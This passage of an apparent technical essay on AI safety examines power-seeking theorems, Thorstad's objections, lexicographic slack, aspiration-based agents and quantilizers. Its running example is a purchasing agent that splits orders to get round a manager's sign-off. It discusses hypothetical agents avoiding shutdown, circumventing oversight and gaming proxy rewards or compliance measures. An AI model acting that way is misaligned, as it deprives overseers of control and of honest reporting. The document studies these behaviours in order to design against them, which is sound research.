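The theorem also requires B to contain n copies of A, where relabelling the outcomes turns A into each copy. Having more options is not enough if they carry different risks. Suppose A contains one option that is certain to produce the first of three outcomes, while B contains two gambles on the other two outcomes, one with odds of 30 to 70 and the other with the odds reversed. If the outcomes have utilities of 10, 9 and 0, a maximizer takes the certain option in four of the six ways of assigning them, because a gamble on 10 and 0 is worth at most 7. The purchasing agent may be in a similar position. If sign-off is certain and every split carries a 1 per cent risk of discovery, the splits are not copies of the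 honest plan, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

### From power-seeking to circumvention

Reaching a larger set of outcomes doesn't always require circumventing a restriction, so whether the theorem bears on restrictions depends on what the restriction rules out. Suppose the company could buy any of 50 chair models, and the manager would approve 5 of them. The agent can get the other 45 only by splitting the order. Those 45 can be divided into nine groups of 5, so at least nine times as many rearrangements of the utility function favour a chair that requires splitting the order as favour one that doesn't. Here the inference from power-seeking to circumvention holds, because getting past the manager makes more outcomes available.

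If a ban on one supplier out of 50 replaces the sign-off rule, the same count favours compliance by 49 to 1. An agent that obeys the ban can still reach 49 outcomes, and breaking it adds only one.

In the original example, splitting the order leads to no new outcome, because the same chairs arrive either way. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the agent to split, but a maximizer splits because doing so saves 1 point. Counting the nine ways of dividing the order as nine outcomes would bring back the problem of listing options.

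The argument is strongest for restrictions that can stop the agent altogether. Shutting the agent down rules out every later outcome except staying off, so avoiding shutdown is the 2021 paper's main example of power-seeking. A manager who suspends the agent's account limits its options in a similar way. But the risk of suspension can also be a reason to comply, because an agent caught splitting orders may lose its account and with it every purchase it could have made.

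The theorem also concerns agents that choose among outcomes and can bring them about. Turner and Tadepalli compare random action to turning a steering wheel at random, and random choice of an outcome to driving to a randomly chosen destination. A purchasing agent that types at random into order forms will almost never produce three valid orders of £900. An agent that picks at random from ten finished plans and carries one out competently will produce them nine times out of ten. Choosing plans at random therefore does not protect the sign-off rule. Carrying them out badly may protect it, but would also keep the agent from buying many chairs.

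### Thorstad's objections

No designer chooses a utility function by shuffling numbers among outcomes. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design an agent, a problem he calls designer neutrality. In a related example, an agent with some moral understanding can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral values favor something other than helping, but nobody infers that a moderately decent agent will probably harm her. Thorstad adds that the rearrangements don't affect what a particular agent does, since it acts on the utility function it has. They matter only if its designers could easily have given it a rearranged one, and that needs an argument.

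Elstner largely accepts this reading in an online reply to critics of the theorems. In his view, the parameter belongs to the training procedure, and the theorems describe the results of selecting from an ensemble of possible agents. This is a weaker claim than that a given agent will probably seek power. For the stronger claim, he cites work by Victoria Krakovna that extends the theorems towards particular trained agents.

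Restrictions allow a partial answer to Thorstad. Designers add them where the utility function is incomplete or suspect, so it may not rank the compliant outcomes highest. But a function that omits sign-off is far from a random rearrangement. The purchasing agent's function rewards savings, and whether savings conflict with sign-off depends on suppliers, discounts and how quickly the manager answers. An estimate of g for this agent is therefore much better evidence than a count of the functions it might have had.

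In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also objects that the theorems establish too little. He distinguishes three claims. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third is that they would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The first claim does not imply the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the rule of law. The second claim does not imply the third either. That gap is serious in an argument about human extinction or disempowerment, but it matters much less here, because a purchasing agent can defeat the sign-off rule without wanting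 anything more than a discount. The bank example still applies, though, because an agent that gave enough weight to the company's rules would not split its orders.

This leads to what Thorstad calls the wise fool problem, which is that the arguments tend to credit agents with enough intelligence to overpower people but too little to grasp the reasons against it. In a 2026 paper, he reports asking GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It said that it would not infect people with tumours to speed up the research. A language model would presumably also understand why a company wants a manager to see large orders. But an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a model will do with an order form, and an agent's understanding of a rule protects the rule only if it affects which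 plan the agent picks. If it does, the agent is no longer using a selection rule that ignores the restriction. Thorstad is therefore disputing that advanced agents will be of the kind the theorem describes, not the theorem itself.

Thorstad's cleverest objection uses the same counting argument to reach a harmless conclusion. In the 2021 model, few reward functions favour shutdown because it is a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep for ever. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender might reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the Dreamland states as much alike, but that reply gives up on counting states. Otherwise the defender has to accept that agents would tend to enter Dreamland,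 which would make the danger easy to remedy.

To build a counterpart to Dreamland for the purchasing agent, suppose the designers add 80 trivially different ways to ask for sign-off, such as by email, by phone or in blue ink. There are now 81 compliant plans and nine splitting ones, so a satisficer that picks uniformly among them chooses a splitting plan only 10 per cent of the time. The added options don't affect a maximizer, for which 101 still beats 100, and they have little effect on an agent that first decides whether to ask the manager and then decides how. The count describes a tendency across utility functions, and adding options can reverse that tendency without changing what a particular maximizer does.

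### Turner's later reservations

Turner later came to agree with a critic that thinking in terms of optimal policies was misguided, and wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He blamed the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward. Turner and Tadepalli had already noted in a footnote that reward changes a network during training, but that the finished network need not pursue reward, especially in situations unlike its training.

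This reservation affects some agents more than others. If a company builds a planner that lists purchasing plans, computes the expected saving of each and feeds the results into a selection rule, the utility function is an explicit part of the planner, and the theorem applies directly. Turner still considers the results informative about such decision-makers, which choose based on the consequences of their decisions. A trained network, however, may contain nothing that corresponds to the reward function. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different rewards would instil different internal goals, which would make the trained agents retargetable through their rewards. Thorstad replies that this conjecture goes well beyond the theorems and needs its own argument.

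Even a highly retargetable training process doesn't necessarily produce an agent that breaks rules. One critic's example is a game that lasts up to a million steps, in which the agent may quit at any point and each possible reward function rewards quitting at one particular step. Early in the game, continuing is the better choice under most of these functions. But a designer who wants the agent to quit at step 436 can reward it for doing so. The purchasing agent's designers could do the same if they knew how to reward respect for sign-off, including in cases they had not foreseen. If they don't know how, retargetability doesn't help, because a procedure that works for any utility function will also work for one that leaves out the manager.

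## Using the slack to favour compliance

A satisficer that picks at random among its good-enough plans may well split the order. If it picked the most compliant of those plans, it would split the order only when the honest plan was not good enough. Designers can build in that preference, so that the agent uses its slack to comply rather than to accept high freight charges.

### Lexicographic choice with slack

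Lexicographic choice works like alphabetical order. The agent ranks its plans by one criterion and uses a second only to separate plans that tie on the first. Exact ties are rare, so an agent that ranks plans by savings first would hardly ever get as far as considering compliance. Slack lets near-ties count as ties:

1. Find the highest expected utility that any plan achieves.
2. Keep every plan within ε of it.
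3. Of those plans, take the one that scores best on a measure of compliance.

With a slack of 2 and a splitting plan that saves 101, the agent keeps every plan worth at least 99. The honest plan is worth 100, so it stays in, and the agent chooses it because it complies. If splitting saved 105, the cut-off would be 103, and the agent would rule out the honest plan before considering compliance. The agent therefore complies exactly when the gain from splitting, g, is no larger than the slack, ε. The number of splitting plans makes no difference. Turner and Tadepalli's general result doesn't apply, because the choice depends on more than expected utilities.

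An agent that can randomize can comply a little more when the gain exceeds the slack. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply the filter to whole policies, which may be randomized. With a gain of 5 and a slack of 2, the most compliant policy that passes the filter splits with probability 0.6, the lowest probability the earlier bound allows.

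*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) describes a version for agents that make a series of decisions. Its example is a car that can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, the car puts those roads first, with no slack. Otherwise it puts travel time first, perhaps with some slack so that it can use more of the self-driving roads.

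Wray and colleagues' algorithm filters actions at every step, so the losses can add up. If each action may lose η and the discount factor is γ, the total loss is at most η + γη + γ²η + …, or η/(1 − γ). To keep the total within δ, they set η = (1 − γ)δ. For a total of 2 and a discount factor of 0.99, that allows only 0.02 per action, so the purchasing agent can't give up 1 point on the chairs even if it never gives up anything else. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such slacks generally too tight for what users want. Wray and colleagues say that designers can relax the per-action limit in practice, but allowing 1 point per action raises the guaranteed limit on the total loss from 2 to 100.

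### Slack or a penalty

A simpler design would subtract 2 from every splitting plan and maximize what is left. If compliance is a yes-or-no matter, this agent behaves almost identically, since it asks the manager whenever splitting gains less than 2. The two designs differ when compliance comes in degrees. Suppose the agent has three plans:

| Plan | Expected saving | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|
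| Split the order secretly | 101 | 0 |
| Split it and tell the manager afterwards | 99.5 | 0.4 |
| Ask first | 98 | 1 |

With a slack of 2, the agent splits the order and tells the manager afterwards. A maximizer that values compliance at a fixed price per point never does this. It splits the order secretly if the price is below 3 and asks first if the price is above 3. Wray and colleagues show more generally that lexicographic choice with slack can lead to policies that no fixed weighting produces. Slack lets the company decide how much money it would give up without having to put a price on each degree of compliance, though in this case a price above 3 would have protected the rule better.

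Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, calculate the slack by solving the task, disabling every action that has a harmful side effect, and solving it again. The difference between the two results is the slack needed to avoid all side effects. For the purchasing agent this is 101 − 100 = 1, which equals g. But a company that could identify every harmful action could also forbid them all. Slack becomes useful when avoiding every side effect is impossible or would worsen the result more than the company will accept.

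One test of the approach used an agent that crosses a grid with puddles. Each move lowers the agent's reward by 1 at high speed and by 2 at low speed, so driving fast through a puddle earns 1 more than driving slowly, but it splashes water. The agent learned that splashing mattered from feedback, such as a person approving or rejecting its actions or correcting it on the way. The method significantly reduced side effects, but it assumes that they correlate with features the agent's model already represents. A purchasing agent could not learn to value sign-off this way if its model covered prices and delivery dates but not who has seen an order.

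### Fixed thresholds and putting compliance first

The same tie-breaker works with a fixed threshold, and the agent then resists any gain as long as an honest plan reaches the threshold.

An agent that learns by *risk-sensitive satisficing*, the rule in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025), stops exploring once it finds an action that beats an aspiration level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) uses the same rule to model choice. The agent values each action by multiplying the action's share of past trials by how far its payoff is above or below the aspiration level. Suppose the purchasing agent has only ever asked for sign-off, saving 100 each time. With an aspiration level of 90, asking is worth 10 and splitting, which it has never tried, is worth 0, so it keeps asking. With an aspiration level of 100.5, asking is worth −0.5, so it tries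 something else. An agent that happened to split first would likewise keep splitting. Neither paper is about safety, but the rule suggests that designers should start such an agent on compliant actions.

Designers could also reverse the order and put compliance before savings. No saving, however large, would then justify a breach beyond whatever tolerance they allow on compliance. Skalse and colleagues used this order in their safety tests, where agents minimized a safety penalty and then maximized reward. In a grid with unsafe squares, one of their three algorithms was the safest of all those tested but earned no reward. At a busy road junction, every algorithm did about as badly on collisions as a random agent, yet still increased its reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but it would be a bad result for the sign-off rule, because an agent that could not learn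 to comply would still learn to save money.

### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a research project hosted at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) that designs agents to meet targets instead of maximizing anything. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) formalizes this approach. The user specifies an aspiration set, which is a range of acceptable expected results, such as buying ten apples or oranges in total for at most €1 each. If the agent has a correct model of its environment and the target is achievable, the algorithm guarantees that the expected results fall within the set.

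For a single quantity such as savings, the agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach after each action. If an action's range contains the target, the agent can take that action. Otherwise it chooses randomly between actions, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target. To reach an expected saving of exactly 90, it could toss a coin between the honest plan, which saves 100, and a more expensive supplier, which saves 80. But it could also reach 90 by mixing the more expensive supplier with a splitting plan that saves 101, so a modest target doesn't by itself stop the agent from circumventing the rule.

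The agent then passes the target on to the next step. Suppose it asks the manager, who is equally likely to reply promptly or slowly. It can save anything from 0 to 120 after a prompt reply and anything from 0 to 80 after a slow one. Its average savings from asking can therefore range from 0 to 100, and a target of 90 is nine-tenths of the way up that range. The agent keeps the same relative position after the reply, so its new target is 108 if the reply is prompt and 72 if it is slow, which average 90. After a slow reply, this agent can reach its target honestly, whereas an agent with a fixed threshold of 90 could not.

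That advantage can disappear if splitting is possible. If the agent could save up to 119 by splitting after a slow reply, its target in that case would be about 89.6. Honest plans reach only 80, so it would have to split some of the time. Designers can avoid this by calculating the ranges from compliant policies alone, so that new ways of splitting don't raise the target. This is possible because the algorithm works with any reference policies whose range contains the target.

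The agent has more freedom when its target is an interval rather than a single number. It picks one candidate action, gives it as much probability as the target permits, and uses other actions to balance the result. Dima and colleagues suggest using this freedom for safety. One of their criteria, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make its environment if it tried or malfunctioned. Another measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, which could be learned from people doing similar work. Splitting an order creates little disorder, so disordering potential would hardly discourage it, but the default-policy criterion would if the company's buyers normally ask for sign-off.

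The company could also write the restriction into the target. The method can cap the probability of an unwanted event, so the target might be an expected saving of at least 90 with at most a 1 per cent chance of an order that bypasses the manager. As long as some plan meets both conditions, the cap holds however much the agent could gain by bypassing the manager.

These agents have had little testing. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a report on a two-month internship supervised by Heitzig, describes promising preliminary results in multi-armed bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Dima and colleagues ran experiments in random environments to estimate how much computation their algorithm needs, but did not test whether the resulting agents behave more safely.

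### Making thought and effort costly

Another way to make an agent pass up small gains is to charge it for looking for them. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, an essay by Kinniment, illustrates this with a machine that sells tickets bearing random numbers between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets but cashes in only the highest. If the best ticket so far is x, another one improves it by (1 − x)²/2 on average. A player who pays c per ticket should therefore stop once x reaches

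1 − √(2c)

At a price of 0.005, the player should stop at 0.9, and at a price of 0.08, at 0.6. The player is still maximizing, but behaves like a satisficer because searching costs money.

Suppose the purchasing agent has found the honest plan, and one in a thousand of the other plans it might think of is a split that gains 1. Considering another plan then gains 0.001 on average. If the effort of considering it outweighs that gain, the agent stops thinking and asks the manager. The protection fails if a split could gain 900, or if the agent thinks of splitting before it thinks of the honest plan.

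Designers may also find it hard to penalise thinking without also penalising acting. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* notes that a general penalty on computation would favour plans that are simpler to carry out. Getting sign-off might mean writing a justification, chasing the manager and answering questions, for a penalty of 3. Filling in three order forms might incur a penalty of 1. The honest plan is then worth 97 and splitting is worth 100, so the penalty has raised the advantage of splitting from 1 to 3. An agent with a slack of 2, which would have complied without the penalty, now splits. The penalty would help if circumvention took more work than compliance, for example if the agent had to forge a signature.

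Kinniment suggests making all plans about equally easy to carry out. For this company, that could mean letting the agent request sign-off with one click. An agent might also avoid the penalty by getting another system to think for it. Kinniment is moderately hopeful about the general idea but does not expect a straightforward version to work in real agents.

### Gaming the measure of compliance

A lexicographic agent still maximizes the compliance score among the good-enough plans, so any flaw in the score matters. Suppose the score only penalizes orders above £1,000 that lack sign-off. Placing three orders of £900 then scores as well as asking the manager, and if the agent breaks the tie by savings, it splits the purchase. A slack of 2 doesn't prevent this, because the score doesn't treat splitting as a breach.

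More slack can make gaming easier. Suppose the measure is the share of all orders with sign-off, and the agent could set up an account that approves everything automatically. Small orders would then have sign-off too, so this plan would score higher on the measure than the honest one. If the plan saves 99, an agent with a slack of 1 rejects it, but an agent with a slack of 2 adopts it.

For this reason, Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing safety criteria. They would have the agent choose at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. This makes the agent less likely to exploit a flaw in the criteria, but also less likely to take the honest plan when the score is right. Feedback from people, as in the puddle experiment, is more promising because a manager can object to three orders for identical chairs even though each is under the limit, but only if the manager sees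 them. With slack, the company doesn't have to decide how much compliance is worth, but it still needs a measure that captures what sign-off is for. If it had one it trusted, it could also use that measure as a penalty in the utility function.

### Modest goals that still conflict

Critics of aspiration-based designs also object that the real danger is conflict between goals, and that an agent can come into conflict with people without maximizing anything. If the chairs must arrive by Friday and the manager is away until Monday, even an agent with no interest in extra savings has a reason to split the order.

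Defenders can reply that a sensible target leaves room for failure. If the agent needs only a 90 per cent chance of delivering on time, and the manager answers in time in 93 per cent of cases, asking the manager is good enough. The pink-car agent would remove the manager to raise its chance of success. But the reply works only if the manager is fairly reliable, because asking alone no longer meets the target if the manager answers in time in only half of cases.

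The company therefore has to decide what happens when no compliant plan is good enough. In step 3 of the lexicographic rule, the agent takes the least bad of the remaining plans, which would mean splitting the order. The slack calculation by Saisubramanian and colleagues instead returns infinity when the task is impossible without side effects, and the user must then specify how much slack to allow. A purchasing agent could likewise check for a compliant plan before starting and, if there is none, ask the company to move the deadline or find another manager.

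## Quantilizers

An agent that uses its slack to favour compliance needs a measure of compliance, and that measure may be flawed. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a design that relies on a record of ordinary behaviour instead, so nobody has to tell the agent what counts as a circumvention. Her quantilizer takes its plans from a base distribution, such as the plans the company's human buyers might follow, weighted by how likely the buyers are to follow each one. It uses its utility function to identify the better plans and chooses among them.

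### The algorithm

A quantilizer has one setting, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and works as follows:

1. Rank the plans in the base distribution by expected utility.
2. Starting from the best, keep plans until their combined base probability reaches q.
3. Pick one of the kept plans at random, in proportion to its base probability.

The fraction q is a share of probability, not of the number of plans or of utility. Suppose the company's buyers pay the list price and ask for sign-off 70 per cent of the time, saving 80. They haggle and ask for sign-off 29 per cent of the time, saving 100, and they split the order 1 per cent of the time, saving 101. With q = 0.1, the agent keeps the top 10 per cent of this probability, ranked by savings. Splitting makes up 1 of those 10 percentage points and haggling the other 9, so the agent splits the order 10 per cent of the time and haggles and asks for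 sign-off 90 per cent of the time.

With q = 1, the agent behaves exactly like the buyers. As q approaches 0, it always takes the best plan a buyer might conceivably follow.

### The bounds on probability and cost

In the example, the agent splits orders ten times as often as the buyers do, and 10 is 1/q. No plan can increase by a larger factor. Write D(a) for the base probability of plan a and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. A kept plan has its base probability divided by q, a plan that straddles the cut-off gets less than that, and a discarded plan gets nothing. So for every plan

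Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Adding up the inequality over any group of plans gives the same limit for the whole group. Listing nine ways of splitting an order instead of one therefore doesn't change the limit, as long as the buyers' total probability of splitting stays the same.

If the buyers would split an order once in a million times, an agent with q = 0.01 splits at most once in 10,000 times. This holds whether splitting gains 1 or 1,000,000, because a larger gain can only move splitting to the top of the ranking. By contrast, an ε-optimal agent with a slack of 2 would have to split with a probability of at least 0.999998 when the gain is 1,000,000. The quantilizer is safer because it forgoes at least 99.99 per cent of that gain, a shortfall in expected utility that no modest slack would allow.

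The limit on probabilities also limits the harm. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of plan a, meaning any damage that the utility function leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

so a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If a split order does 50,000 worth of hidden damage and the buyers split once in a million times, their behaviour costs 0.05 per purchase on average. With q = 0.01, the agent's costs at most 5. The designers don't need to know which plans are harmful or why. They only need to be confident that the buyers' average hidden cost is small enough to multiply by 1/q.

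MIRI illustrates this with a system tasked with curing cancer. Increasing the rate of some other fatal illness would reduce cancer rates, and a badly specified utility function might rank that plan highly. But if such a bizarre plan has very little probability under the base distribution, the quantilizer can raise that probability by at most a factor of 1/q.

### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all agents guaranteed to have an expected hidden cost at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be.

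The proof first shows that an acceptable agent can't pick any plan more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If an agent exceeded this cap for some plan, the hidden cost might fall entirely on that plan, and the agent's expected cost would then exceed the limit. The proof then shows that a quantilizer gets the most utility possible under the cap, because it gives the best plan as much probability as the cap allows, then the second-best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

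The theorem assumes that the designers know only the average hidden harm under the base distribution, and that they judge an agent by its worst case. If they knew that only split orders were harmful, they could remove those and maximize over the rest. The theorem also covers only a single decision, and its guarantee can weaken greatly over a long series of decisions.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that adding a bonus for human-like plans to the utility function and maximizing the total can go arbitrarily badly, so it does not give the same protection. The maximizer settles on a single plan and follows it every time. If the buyers follow that plan once in 1,000 times, the agent has raised the plan's probability by a factor of 1,000. If plans vary continuously, for example because each one includes an exact delivery time, every plan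 has a base probability of zero and the factor has no limit.

### Small gains still matter below the cap

A quantilizer ranks its plans by value, so a tiny difference in value can change what it does. Suppose human buyers split 5 per cent of their orders and q = 0.05. If every splitting plan is worth even 0.001 more than every honest plan, the top 5 per cent consists entirely of splitting plans, so the agent splits every order. If the splitting plans are worth 0.001 less, they fall to the bottom of the ranking and the agent never splits.

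In general, if the circumventing plans rank first and have a combined base probability of b, the agent circumvents the restriction with probability

b/q, or 1 if b is larger than q

When the gain turns positive, a quantilizer's probability of splitting jumps from 0 to b/q, whereas a maximizer's jumps to 1. If b is one in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's jump is negligible. If b and q are both 5 per cent, the quantilizer splits with certainty, as a maximizer does. The restriction is therefore protected when b, the rate at which buyers break it, is much lower than q, and the size of the gain hardly matters.

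### Choosing the fraction

A smaller q raises both the agent's expected utility and the limit on its hidden cost. Suppose the buyers' savings are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and their hidden cost averages 0.5 per purchase.

| q | Average saving | Largest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |

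The guarantee is best at q = 0.1, and at q = 0.01 it is no better than copying the buyers. But a company that lowers q from 0.1 to 0.01 sees only that its average saving rises from 95 to 99.5, not that the limit on hidden cost rises from 5 to 50. *Embedded Agency* raises this as a practical problem. Increasing the risk seems to improve performance until the system fails, so users are tempted to keep increasing it.

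Whether any q works well depends on how savings correlate with hidden costs. In the first example, where the buyers split 1 per cent of the time, an agent with q = 0.5 splits only 2 per cent of orders, but it pays the list price 40 per cent of the time and so saves only 92 on average. With q = 0.1, it saves 100.1 on average but splits one order in ten. With q = 0.01, it always splits. If splitting were the only way to save more than 80, no value of q would give the company large savings without many split orders, and the fault would lie with the utility function.

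A possible variant keeps every plan within, say, 5 per cent of the best, instead of the top 5 per cent of the base distribution. This avoids mediocre plans, and in the same example it splits only about 3 per cent of orders. But like any rule that measures slack from the best plan, it excludes honest haggling once splitting saves enough. Even then, the ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.1 would split only 10 per cent of the time.

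Another idea is to exclude the highest-ranked plans as well. An agent that ignored the best 5 per cent of plans and sampled from the next 10 per cent would never split in this example, because all the splits are in the top 1 per cent. This works only if the circumventions are concentrated at the very top, because a split that saved less could still fall within the sampled range.

Making good honest plans common is more reliable. Suppose the company trains its buyers to haggle, and they now haggle honestly 79 per cent of the time, pay the list price 20 per cent of the time and still split orders 1 per cent of the time. The company can then set q at 0.5. The agent saves about 100 on average, much as it did with q = 0.1, but it splits only 2 per cent of orders.

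### Best-of-n sampling

A simple way to approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is to draw 1,000 plans from the base distribution, keep the ten with the highest expected utility and pick one of those at random. The cap on probabilities still holds. A plan with base probability D(a) appears 1,000 × D(a) times on average, and the agent picks each copy with a probability of at most one in ten, so it follows the plan with a probability of at most 100 × D(a).

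In best-of-n sampling, the agent draws n plans from the base distribution and keeps only the best. Developers use this method with language models by having the model write n answers, scoring each with a reward model (a second network that estimates how good an answer is), and returning the one with the highest score. No answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so n plays the role of 1/q.

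If circumventing plans rank first and have a base probability of b, the agent picks one whenever at least one appears in the sample:

P(circumvention) = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

If b is one in 10,000, this is about 1 per cent for n = 100 and about 63 per cent for n = 10,000. The next table compares best-of-n with the corresponding quantilizer.

| Base probability of splitting | q = 0.05 | Best of 20 | q = 0.01 | Best of 100 |
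|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 20 | 100% | 64% | 100% | 99.4% |

A quantilizer and best-of-n sampling behave almost the same when splitting is rare. When splitting is common, best-of-n splits somewhat less often than the quantilizer, because a sample may happen to contain only honest plans.

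### Hidden effects that may be good

The limit on expected cost depends on the assumption that hidden effects are never good. Carey drops this assumption and divides the true value of a plan into its explicit reward, which the utility function measures, and its implicit reward, which is everything else the designers care about. He assumes that the human demonstrations are adequate, meaning that their average implicit reward is at least −k for some known k. The best strategy then depends on what else the designers know.

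| Implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit | A quantilizer |
| Has a lower limit but no upper limit | Either maximizing or copying the demonstrations |
| Has no limit in either direction | Copying the demonstrations |

If the implicit reward is at most c, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q minus c × (1 − q)/q. In Taylor's original setting, c = 0, so the last term is zero.

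An example with two suppliers shows where that term comes from. Human buyers send half their orders to a local firm whose chairs last for decades, a hidden benefit of M, and half to a cheap firm whose chairs soon break, a hidden loss of M. The buyers' average hidden effect is zero, so k = 0. The cheap firm saves more money, so an agent with q = 0.5 always uses it, which causes a hidden loss of M on every order. Carey's formula gives exactly that loss when c = M, and the loss could be arbitrarily large if M could.

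The quantilizer keeps the buyers' harmful choices and discards the good ones that made up for them. MIRI also acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If losses are limited but benefits are not, the designers can maximize and accept the worst loss, or copy the buyers and accept k. Carey proves that no option between these two has a better guarantee than both.

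Sign-off probably has an upper limit of this kind. A manager who checks an order can prevent a bad purchase, but the benefit is unlikely to exceed the value of the order. This framework would be harder to apply to an agent that runs the whole company, since its ordinary decisions could do enormous good or harm.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments. In each one, he gave the agent a proxy reward that differed from the true objective.

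In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finishing line on the right-hand hill as quickly as possible. The proxy rewarded the agent at every moment for being further to the right. An agent trained to maximize the proxy stayed on the hill and never crossed the line, because finishing would have ended the rewards. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, and the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward at the ankle. The maximizer leaned forward until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary game score. The maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely and score points, but Carey subtracted a hidden penalty for doing this.

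To build the quantilizers, Carey used 901 recorded human runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. He ranked the runs by proxy reward, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to imitate them. An imitator trained on all the runs served as a second baseline.

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three environments. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger values of q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators. Carey states in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but this is true in all three environments only when the baseline is the maximizer.

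Hopper shows why moderate optimization can help. Human runs with more forward lean tended to be better, so imitating the runs with the most lean produced a better hopper. The correlation broke down only when an agent leaned much further forward than the hopper had in any human run.

The results do not follow the theory closely. The theory gave a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because the hidden effect could never be positive there, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper. A quantilizer can do somewhat worse than the imitator without contradicting the guarantee, which only limits how much worse it can do. Carey also points out that the agents had only samples from the base distribution and that their networks only approximated a quantilizer. Small samples may have contributed to the mismatch, since at q = 0.01 a quantilizer had about 38 Hopper runs to learn from, but only nine of Mountain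 Car and four of Video Pinball.

### Later evidence from language models

The closest evidence since then comes from best-of-n sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a threshold for n beyond which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. The paper also examines a softer version that picks among the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked.

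*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the problem to reward models that are accurate only on typical answers. A larger n gives the model more chances to produce an unusual answer that the reward model overrates. The paper leaves the sampling unchanged and lowers the scores of atypical answers. A purchasing agent could do the same by deducting more from a plan's estimated savings the less the plan resembled the orders in its records. This would discourage splitting only if the agent's measure of resemblance detected the missing sign-off.

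*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) replaces best-of-n with a procedure that accepts or rejects each sampled answer and penalizes the χ² (chi-squared) divergence from the base model. This divergence is the average ratio of an answer's new probability to its base probability, taken over the answers the new procedure gives, minus 1. A quantilizer limits the largest such ratio, whereas this method discourages a large average. Like the quantilizer's, its guarantees depend on the base model giving good answers enough probability for sampling to find them.

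### Randomizing over outcomes

A quantilizer can also work without drawing on human behaviour if harmful options are rare enough. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that may receive false rewards in some states of their environment. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there.

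Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and at most 0.1 per cent of states give false rewards. If high-reward states are sufficiently common and the threshold is about 0.97, the quantilizing agent's long-run average reward falls short of the best possible by at most 0.06. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward can miss nearly all the available true reward, because the highest observed rewards may be false. In a small grid-based test, quantilizing agents earned more true reward than Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, although their results varied more.

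What an agent randomizes over makes a large difference. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to an honest state and many actions lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher reward. An agent that chooses randomly among actions almost always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that chooses randomly between the two states ends up there half the time. The purchasing agent likewise split less often when it first tossed a coin between complying and splitting, but to build in that coin toss, its designers would have to know that this was the distinction that mattered.

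Randomizing over whole policies reintroduces the problem, because many high-reward policies may all get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore give a general version that selects policies that get their rewards from different states, but they describe it as impractical because of the data and computation it needs.

### Where the base distribution comes from

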